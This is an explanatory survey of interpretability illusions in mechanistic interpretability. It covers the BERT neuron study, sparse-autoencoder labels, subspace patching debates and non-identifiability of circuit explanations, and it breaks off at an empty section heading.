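# Interpretability illusions and non-identifiability in mechanistic explanations of neural networks

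## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and how the first illusion was found in BERT

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal parts to explain what the network does. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what the arithmetic computes, so people choose how the network learns, but nobody writes the program it ends up running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces modern attempts to recover that program back to 2014, when researchers found that early layers of image networks responded to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. By 2022, researchers had moved on to language models and were proposing whole algorithms to explain them.

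A proposed mechanistic explanation can pass the usual tests and still misdescribe the network, which the literature calls an interpretability illusion. Several incompatible explanations can also pass the same tests, so that the tests do not single out one of them (non-identifiability). Both problems depend on the strong claim a mechanistic explanation makes, which is that the network runs a particular algorithm and that particular parts of it carry out particular steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* builds this claim into its definition of the field, which requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

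### A worked example: predicting a name

The standard example concerns GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store ...", it favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 100,000 sentences of this form and found that it preferred the right name in 99.3%. The paper proposes that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Many programs could follow these steps, but the proposal is mechanistic because it also assigns each step to a part of the network.

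GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token position. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The numbers a network computes at some internal point for a given input are its activations there. The 768 activations in each list can be treated as one vector, a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction is a line through the origin of this space, and a subspace is a flat region through the origin, usually with more than one dimension. Researchers often suppose that a network stores a concept along a direction. For instance, the vector's position along one direction might encode whether the repeated name came first or second.

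Attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. MLP layers are blocks of neurons that process each position separately, so they cannot by themselves move "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end.

Wang and colleagues' circuit, the set of components they think produces the behaviour, contains 26 attention heads in seven groups. At the second "John", two groups of heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) read this information and pass on the position of the first "John" and, with less effect, the name itself. Name mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy the one they attend to into the output. The S-inhibition signal reduces their attention to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

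Most of the evidence comes from patching, which means running the network on one input while replacing a chosen activation with its value from another input. Some papers call this an interchange intervention. For example, a second prompt might read "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a bottle of milk to", where the repeated name comes first. We run the network on the Mary-and-John prompt, but replace the position signal from the S-inhibition heads with its value from the Anna-and-Tom prompt. If the explanation is right, the name movers should avoid the first name and copy the second, and the network should answer "John". This is the wrong way to finish the sentence, but it is what the algorithm would output with its position variable set to "first". Interchange accuracy is the share of patches that produce the predicted output.

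Wang and colleagues instead measured the margin between the network's raw scores for the two names, but the logic is the same. When they patched the heads at the second "John" using sentences with an altered position signal, the margin fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much. So those heads pass on the repeated name's position and very little about which name it was.

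One can also patch only part of an activation. If $h$ is the original vector, $h_s$ the vector from the other prompt and $v$ a direction of length one, then

$$h' = h + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h)\,v$$

changes the component along $v$ and leaves everything else alone. This allows much finer claims about where a variable sits, though whether patching a subspace can create the effect it seems to find is the subject of a dispute that includes *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

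When every head outside the GPT-2 circuit is replaced by an average value, the margin between the two names stays at 87% of its original 3.56. But a smaller circuit, without some of the heads, matches the full network at least as closely, so this test alone does not establish which heads belong. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and checked whether the two still agreed. They mostly did when the heads were chosen at random or by group, but a deliberate search for disagreement found sets of heads for which the margins differed by as much as 3.09. One reason for the disagreement is redundancy. When all the name movers are removed, other heads perform their function, and the margin drops by only 5%. The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers, although the network needs those after the first layer to do the task.

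The explanation makes predictions that can fail, which counts in its favour. If the network finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating Mary too should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the network favoured the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

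### Neuron 221

All of this takes a lot of work for one kind of sentence. An older and much easier way to interpret a part of a network is to run many inputs through the network, pick out the ones that activate the part most strongly, and look for what they have in common. This method had given attractive results on image networks. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened when a team at Google Research tried it on BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into vectors.

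Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggests that the neuron detects song titles. Among passages from Wikipedia, with the network unchanged, the same neuron responded most to sentences that open with a date and report an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Among sentences from online novels, the top examples all describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each collection suggests a clear interpretation of the neuron, but the three interpretations are unrelated.

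To find out how common this was, the team assembled 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering benchmark, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT adds a marker token in front of every sentence, and the team used the final-layer vector at that marker, which has 768 numbers, as the sentence's embedding. A neuron is one of the 768 coordinates. A sentence's activation along any direction, including a neuron's, is the dot product of its embedding with that direction.

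Two annotators then looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. A set contained the ten top-activating sentences for a neuron or for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
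|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top-ten sets also covered more sentences, almost seven of the ten on average, compared with about five in the random sets that had a pattern. Across the four corpora, each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns. The samples are small, so a 95% confidence interval around either of the two high figures runs from roughly 60% to 90%. Samples of this size could miss a modest advantage for neurons over random directions, but sampling error could not explain the gap between either of them and the random sentences.

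### Why the patterns appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the corpora, the geometry of BERT's embeddings and the annotators. The four corpora occupy largely separate regions of the embedding space, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its embedding with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction in one corpus may therefore be far from the furthest sentences in another, so there is no reason for their contents to match.

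That explains why the patterns change between corpora, but not why they appear at all. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, and neighbours share a topic whether or not the direction has anything to do with it. The team compared how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). The difference fits the hypothesis, but both figures are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, and in two of the four corpora, tested separately, the difference is not significant at the usual threshold.

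A few odd sentences also take up many of the top-ten places. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric reached the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. These sentences don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted after the most isolated 10% were removed.

People tend to see patterns, some more readily than others. One of the six annotators reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, and another reported 1.6. The two annotators of a set sometimes both saw a pattern even when the sentences were random.

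BERT may still have meaningful directions. The paper distinguishes three ways a concept could be encoded in the space, which readers cannot tell apart from top-ten lists. A global concept becomes steadily more common along some direction, from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only inside the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is just a cluster, as when sentences about mathematics sit close together but no direction leads to more and more mathematics.

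To look for concepts that do have a direction, the team sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 tokens, all common enough in all four corpora, appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs. Chance would give 1.7%, because only 2 of the 120 possible orderings are steady. In all four corpora, 1.9% of pairs passed, while chance would give $(1/60)^4$, or less than one in ten million, if the corpora were independent. So some global directions may well exist. The tokens that most often behave this way are quotation marks and words like "can", "is" and "are", which suggests that the directions track style or grammar more than subject matter.

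### The random directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using more corpora to deal with labels that change from one corpus to another. Their result for random directions is more damaging, because more corpora do not fix it. Annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences from random directions in BERT's embedding space, and in 80% of the sets from neurons, though nobody thinks an arbitrary direction has its own function in the network. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.82, which is close to 1, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences should hardly change anyone's belief that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

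Neurons may score like arbitrary directions because BERT stores its concepts along directions that do not line up with neurons. Even then, the test would need to score the right directions higher than the wrong ones, and there is little room for that when top-ten lists for arbitrary directions already have a success rate above 80%.

The text in a corpus that most activates a neuron may still activate it far less than other inputs could. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used gradient ascent to construct artificial input vectors that activate a BERT neuron as strongly as possible. The best real word reached about 3% of that activation. The artificial vectors resemble no actual word, though, so it is unclear whether we can learn much about a neuron's role in ordinary text from its response to them.

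### Reading labels off top examples since then

Some later work tries to avoid the illusion by choosing neurons more carefully and using broader text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons whose output weights point towards one particular next token, which gives an independent reason to expect each neuron to have a stable role. They also used a corpus that mixes code, books and academic writing, and nearly all their sets of top prompts drew on three or more of its parts. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines a corpus of chatbot conversations with one of web pages, and allows each neuron to have several concepts.

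The larger change has been to explain networks in terms of learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature. An encoder determines when the feature switches on, and the feature then adds its decoder direction to the sum. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Like the BERT study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that the coordinate axes of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. The learned features were more interpretable than such baselines, even on text fragments picked at random instead of from those that activated the features most strongly.

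Labels for these features may have the same problem. Usually, one language model now writes a label from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and another uses only that label to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 200 features per autoencoder this way on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Fully trained features averaged 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50. Features whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points averaged 0.88.

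This result is less similar to the BERT one than it looks. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, an angle of up to 37 degrees, which leaves real room for learning, and the encoder trained freely. Korznikov and colleagues also tried the reverse, freezing the encoder at random values while training the decoder and each feature's threshold for switching on. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore depend partly on training, but barely on whether the decoder directions were free to move far from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

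Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, both with trained weights and with random weights. In many settings the label scores were similar, especially for the larger models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high average score cannot show that the features belong to a learned computation. Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, so a feature can detect that word without reflecting anything the network learned in training.

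Labels also fail when someone uses them to write new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which were not activated by any passage written to fit the label, though for three of them the way the passages began may have caused the failure. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature publicly labelled as web development instructions. Text about that topic did not activate it, and the feature turned out to respond to the programming language Dart. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These two cases were hand-picked in a paper that promotes a rival labelling method, so they can't be used to estimate how often labels go wrong. In both cases, much as with neuron 221, the label is a reasonable summary of some examples but is wrong about the rule behind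 them.

Practice has improved in response to these worries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten examples from the top of a feature's activation range and five from each quarter of the range. It then tests the label on passages where a similar feature is active but the labelled feature is not. This produces better descriptions of when a feature activates. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that testing on other corpora can reject a label that fits only one corpus, but that whether the network uses the direction is a separate causal question.

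### What critics make of it

Critics of mechanistic interpretability often cite the BERT result. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, list it as one of five disappointments, alongside two methods for image networks, a laborious circuit study of a 70-billion-parameter model, and sparse autoencoders. Their main argument is about complexity and does not depend on BERT. They argue that reducing terabytes of weights to an explanation a person can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, loses information, including the rare cases that matter most for safety. They use BERT only to show that a neuron's apparent role can disappear on new data, and they leave out the random directions, which would have been stronger evidence for their case.

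No one seems to have replied directly to their use of the BERT result. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses the general form of the complexity argument, that faithful explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use. The critics are right about the method used on BERT but generalise from it too quickly. Bolukbasi and colleagues never altered a neuron to see what would change downstream, and neither does anyone who labels a unit from its top examples. Wang and colleagues did intervene, using patching, so an objection to their circuit has to be an objection to that method.

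## When patching a subspace creates the effect it seems to find

Patching a whole attention head replaces its output vector with one it produced on another prompt. Patching along one direction combines part of one vector with the rest of another, and the result may be a vector the network never produces on any input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the network's output in the predicted way even when the direction plays no part in its normal computation.

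### An ignored direction plus a dormant one

If we write $\Delta = h_s - h$ for the difference between the two prompts' activations, the formula for patching along a direction $v$ of length one becomes

$$h' = h + (v\cdot\Delta)\,v.$$

The formula uses $v$ twice. The factor $v\cdot\Delta$ measures how much the two prompts differ along $v$, and the final $v$ sets the direction in which the activation moves. The patch can work only if the prompts differ along $v$ and the later layers respond to movement along $v$, but one part of $v$ can meet the first condition and another part the second.

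Suppose $v = (n+d)/\sqrt2$, where $n$ and $d$ are perpendicular and have length one. The prompts differ along $n$, but the later weights ignore it. The later weights would respond to $d$, but $d$ is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on normal inputs. Patching along $n$ alone has no effect because nothing downstream reads it, and patching along $d$ alone barely moves the activation. Patching along $v$ gives

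$$h' = h + \tfrac12 (n\cdot\Delta)(n+d),$$

so the difference along $n$ now produces movement along $d$, which the later layers do read.

The paper's toy network multiplies a number $x$ by the weights $(1,0,1)$ to get three hidden units, then combines these with the weights $(0,2,1)$. The hidden state is therefore $(x,0,x)$ and the output is $x$. The first unit varies but doesn't affect the output, the second would affect it but is always zero, and the third carries the signal. The hidden states for $x'=5$ and $x=1$ differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, so patching from $x'$ into $x$ along this direction adds $(2,2,0)$ to $(1,0,1)$. The hidden state becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, as if the input had been 5, although the third unit is still 1.

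Few people would choose such a direction by hand, but gradient descent might find it. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher proposes an algorithm, then picks one of its variables and a place in the network to look for it. For each pair of prompts, the algorithm determines what the output for one prompt should be if that variable took its value from the other. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the subspace until patching it makes those outputs likely. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a general form of DAS, which learns an invertible matrix that rewrites the activation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. The training objective depends only on the output, so the third unit scores no better than a mixture that has the same effect.

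### Can the toy network tell them apart?

Makelov and colleagues detect such mixtures by splitting a direction into its components in the null space and row space of the next weight matrix, then patching along the row-space component alone. If the effect disappears, it depended on variation that the matrix maps to zero.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test would also reject $(0,0,1)$, the direction that is supposed to be genuine. The output depends only on a vector's component along $(0,2,1)$, which for $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. When this component is used in the patch formula as it stands, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. They leave out the same calculation for the mixed direction, the supposed illusion. Its row-space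 part is about $(0,0.57,0.28)$, which raises the output to 2.6 and keeps 40% of the effect, twice as much as the genuine direction keeps.

However, the patch formula requires a vector of length one, and these have lengths of about 0.45 and 0.63. Because $v$ appears twice, the effect scales with the square of its length, which exactly accounts for the 20% and 40%. Rescaled to length one, both vectors become $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$. The patch then adds $(0,1.6,0.8)$ to the hidden state and the output is 5, so both directions keep their full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the genuine direction look even worse.

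Wu and colleagues are still right that the toy network can't support the distinction. Its single output depends on only one direction in the hidden space, so every direction with any effect has the same row-space component up to scale. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in this example artificial. They rotate the hidden coordinates so that $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ becomes the axis that carries the signal, while one of the other axes is ignored and the other is dormant. In these coordinates, $(0,0,1)$ is a mixture of the ignored and dormant axes. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network copies its input in two different ways, and that neither description is an illusion.

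A real network provides more evidence. The row space of an MLP layer's output matrix has hundreds of dimensions, so different directions can have different projections onto it. Relabelling the coordinates as in the toy network would also mix an MLP layer's activations with those of the residual stream, and there is independent evidence that different parts of the network have different functions.

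### The test in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues studied the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small, where heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) pass the position signal to the name movers in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these heads and the name movers, but the original circuit study found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in the space of this MLP's 3,072 hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both directions on names, places and sentence templates that were not in the training data.

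The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, every direction can affect something downstream, so the team used the directions read by the three main name movers as a stand-in for the row space. They measured how much each patch reduced the margin between the right and wrong names. At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% the names tie on average, and above 100% the network tends to score the wrong name higher, which is the aim of the patch.

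| What the patch replaces | MLP layer 8: drop in margin | Interchange accuracy | Residual stream: drop in margin | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole activation | -8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP layer, patching only the row-space part of the direction keeps less than a third of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly raises the network's confidence in the right name. Wu and colleagues report that the original code rescales the parts to length one, so the effect isn't smaller because the row-space part is shorter than the full direction. In the residual stream, patching the direction, its row-space part or the whole activation has similar effects. The only heads whose output along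 the residual-stream direction depends on the order of the names are those that the circuit study found to write the position signal.

Makelov and colleagues got much the same result with 100 dimensions, which suggests that the problem isn't just a single direction badly capturing a position that the layer stores in several dimensions. Patching the 100-dimensional subspace reduced the margin by 62%. When they split each of its 100 basis vectors into null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional space these parts span, the margin fell by only 17%, even though the larger space contains the smaller one.

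They also trained DAS on the activations of a version of the layer with random weights, then added the change that the patch caused in this random layer's output to the real layer's output. The resulting direction reduced the margin even more than the original one. The random layer has learned nothing about the task, though it receives position information from the residual stream. So we can infer from such a direction where a layer sits in the network, but not what it has learned to do. They argue that most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream will contain such a direction.

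Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. GPT-2 gets the task right about 92% of the time, and in a study of a larger model, Alpaca, they saw interchange accuracies of around 85%. A researcher who relied on accuracy would have discarded the MLP direction and not been misled. Makelov and colleagues reply that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so a single component will rarely flip the answer.

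The reply also argues that the margin can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the margin by about 50% without changing the answer. This is correct, but GPT-2 starts far from even odds. Its average margin of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and a 46.7% drop in the margin would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. The direction therefore has a substantial effect for the wrong reason, but it would not have passed the test that DAS's developers use.

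### Facts, and why editing them says little about where they are

The effect is stronger for facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, Makelov and colleagues used prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and trained a direction in one MLP layer to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching along such directions often changed the answer, but patching only their row-space parts or the whole layer had almost no effect.

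Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. The direction only had to produce one known answer, and would probably fail on any other fact. They would not endorse this use of DAS, and they have a good case. Their criticism does not apply to the name-prediction experiment, which tested on new names and templates.

The experiment is more useful for what it implies about editing. ROME, a method from 2022, changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the output matrix $W$ of an MLP layer:

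$$W' = W + ab^\top.$$

For an activation $u$, the edited layer adds $(b\cdot u)\,a$ to its output. In effect, $b$ detects the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and $a$ pushes the network towards the new answer. A patch along $v$ adds $(v\cdot\Delta)\,Wv$. If we choose $a=(v\cdot\Delta)\,Wv$ and any $b$ with $b\cdot u=1$, the edit and the patch have identical effects on the layer's output at that token. Makelov and colleagues also did the reverse, approximating ROME's edits with interventions on one direction. The interventions closely matched the edits in layers 20 to 35. Without the null-space part, the interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means certainty in the new answer.

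So a rank-one edit needs a layer whose activations identify the subject and later layers that respond to the change, but it does not need a layer that stores the old fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Such an edit is fine as a way to change the network, but its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

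### When a part has more effect than the whole

It may seem odd that one direction in the MLP layer can have more effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a general explanation. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output margin with respect to the activation. To first order, patching along $v$ changes the margin by

$$(w\cdot v)(v\cdot\Delta).$$

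The effects of patching along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation only if the other directions have a net effect of the opposite sign. For example, let $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(0,1)$, so that the input changes only the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second. Replacing the whole activation has no effect, but patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has an effect of $+\tfrac12$ and patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ has an effect of $-\tfrac12$. If we report only the first patch, we wrongly suggest that the change in input affects the output.

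This is common. Across six small language models, DAS with its usual training objective had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The excess was usually modest, and its median was 14% of the effect of switching the entire input. Most of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-state effect at each site instead of making the desired answer as likely as possible. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this to the objective too.

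At 4,300 of the sites, DAS found a direction with an effect even though patching the whole state had no detectable positive effect. The median effect of these directions was only 4% of the effect of switching the input. Some of these sites may also matter in ways the comparison can't detect, because it replaces the states at the ends of at most two phrases at a time, and some effects may need three.

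This comparison of effect sizes doesn't show whether a direction is the right one. In the GPT-2 table, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the toy network, patching the mixed direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so the comparison would not flag it.

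### Patched states that leave the normal range

An unnatural state does not by itself discredit an explanation. The toy network's natural states all have the form $(x,0,x)$, so no input can produce either the patched state $(3,2,1)$ or the state $(1,0,5)$ that results from patching along the third unit. Grant and colleagues found departures from the natural range with all three kinds of intervention they examined, including DAS, and they distinguish harmless departures from "pernicious" ones.

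A departure is harmless for most claims if it lies along directions that the later computation ignores, but pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and one hidden unit is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input turns it into an A, as intended, but for one of the two B inputs the whole score comes from that unit. This is fine for someone who only wants to control the output, but not for someone who claims that the network recognises an A this way.

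Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off shows exactly which patches depend on them. For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on a gendered-pronoun task came mainly through the planted pathways. In GPT-2 small, DAS succeeded on about 90% of pairs while mostly relying on the wrong mechanism. This weakens the argument that the illusion occurs only when accuracy is too low to accept, although Liu and Chen had to build the pathways first. On subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2's own signal is strong, at most 7% of successes used the planted pathways.

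Rejecting patched states that are far from natural ones does not work well as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, the successes that depended on planted pathways were closer to natural states than the genuine successes were, in all four models. Liu and Chen had better results with a check downstream of the patch. They forced later MLP neurons back into the range seen on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. This check separates false successes from genuine ones well when individual neurons leave their range, but it is unreliable when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual.

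In unmodified models, the downstream test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. The exception came when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most important directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the remaining successes on subject-verb agreement then depended on neurons outside their normal range, but without a planted pathway to switch off, there is no way to confirm what this means. The low rates do not necessarily conflict with the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found at nine sites in ten. Roughly half of that excess runs through attention, while Liu and Chen constrained only MLP neurons at the final token and counted only cases where those neurons supplied more than a typical margin.

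### Checks for a subspace claim

A claim that a subspace carries a variable is much more credible if it passes the following checks. None of them is sufficient alone.

- Test the subspace on prompts that share no names or templates with the training set, and report both interchange accuracy and the change in margin.
- Replace the whole activation at the same site. If the subspace has more effect, the excess is not evidence about what the network does there.
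- Remove the null-space part, rescale what is left to length one, and patch again. In the residual stream, this requires a decision about which later components count as readers.
- Repeat the search with random weights in the layer. If it works equally well, the original result does not show that the layer learned anything relevant.
- Find out which components write to the subspace on normal inputs and which ones read it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream where possible, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it.
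- Hold later neurons to their normal range and see whether the effect survives. If it does not, the patch probably used a hidden pathway. If it does, an unusual combination of normal values could still be responsible.

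## How many explanations fit one network

Each of these checks tests one explanation at a time, so even an explanation that passes all of them may have a rival that also passes. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it. If we can observe only the sum of two numbers, for instance, no amount of data will identify either of them, because 2 and 3 have the same sum as 1 and 4. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour meets the field's usual criteria.

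They define an explanation as an algorithm together with its location in the network. Two explanations are incompatible if they have different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different locations.

### Two algorithms for XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained MLPs small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main task was exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is "at least one, but not both":

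$$(a \lor b)\land\lnot(a\land b)$$

Another is "only the first, or only the second":

$$(a\land\lnot b)\lor(b\land\lnot a)$$

The two formulas always have the same output, but their intermediate steps differ.

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

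Suppose we run each algorithm on the input (1, 0) but give one intermediate step its value from (0, 1). If we do this to "a or b", the output stays at 1, because that step is 1 on both inputs. If we do it to "a and not b", that step drops to 0 while "b and not a" is still 0, so the output becomes 0. The formulas are therefore different claims about what happens inside the network.

Researchers usually look for such an algorithm in one of two ways. Some start with the circuit. They find a set of neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what each neuron computes. Méloux and colleagues judge the circuit by how well it replicates the behaviour, and the interpretation by whether the gates consistently match the circuit's activations. Others start with an algorithm and look for neurons or subspaces that give it a high interchange accuracy, as DAS does.

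To interpret a neuron as a gate, we must decide which activations count as 1. Consider a network that computes XOR with two hidden neurons, $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, a+b-1)$, and outputs the first minus twice the second. The first neuron's activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so it is an "or" gate if the cut-off is 0.5 and an "and" gate if the cut-off is 1.5. The second neuron is active only on (1, 1), so it is an "and" gate. The higher cut-off fails the consistency check, because two "and" gates would have the same values on (0, 0) and (0, 1), where the network's outputs differ. We can still pass the check if we count a high activation as 0 and a low one as 1 and adjust the output gate to match, but that is arguably the same explanation in different notation.

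### Counting the explanations

The main XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and each had 535.8 valid gate interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy. That count includes only minimal mappings, which have no superfluous neurons.

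As network width increased from two to five neurons per layer, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Part of this increase reflects the larger number of candidates. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output has 10 connections at width two and 40 at width five, so the number of possible sets of connections grows from about a thousand to about a trillion. The share of candidates that pass may well have fallen.

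Training one network on up to four tasks at once reduced the counts but did not make the explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues also searched part of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 circuits there.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines what determines the number of equivalent circuits in similar small networks. Wider hidden layers again led to many more circuits. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. Together with the multi-task result, these findings suggest that a network has more competing explanations when it has more capacity than its task needs.

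### Redundant pathways

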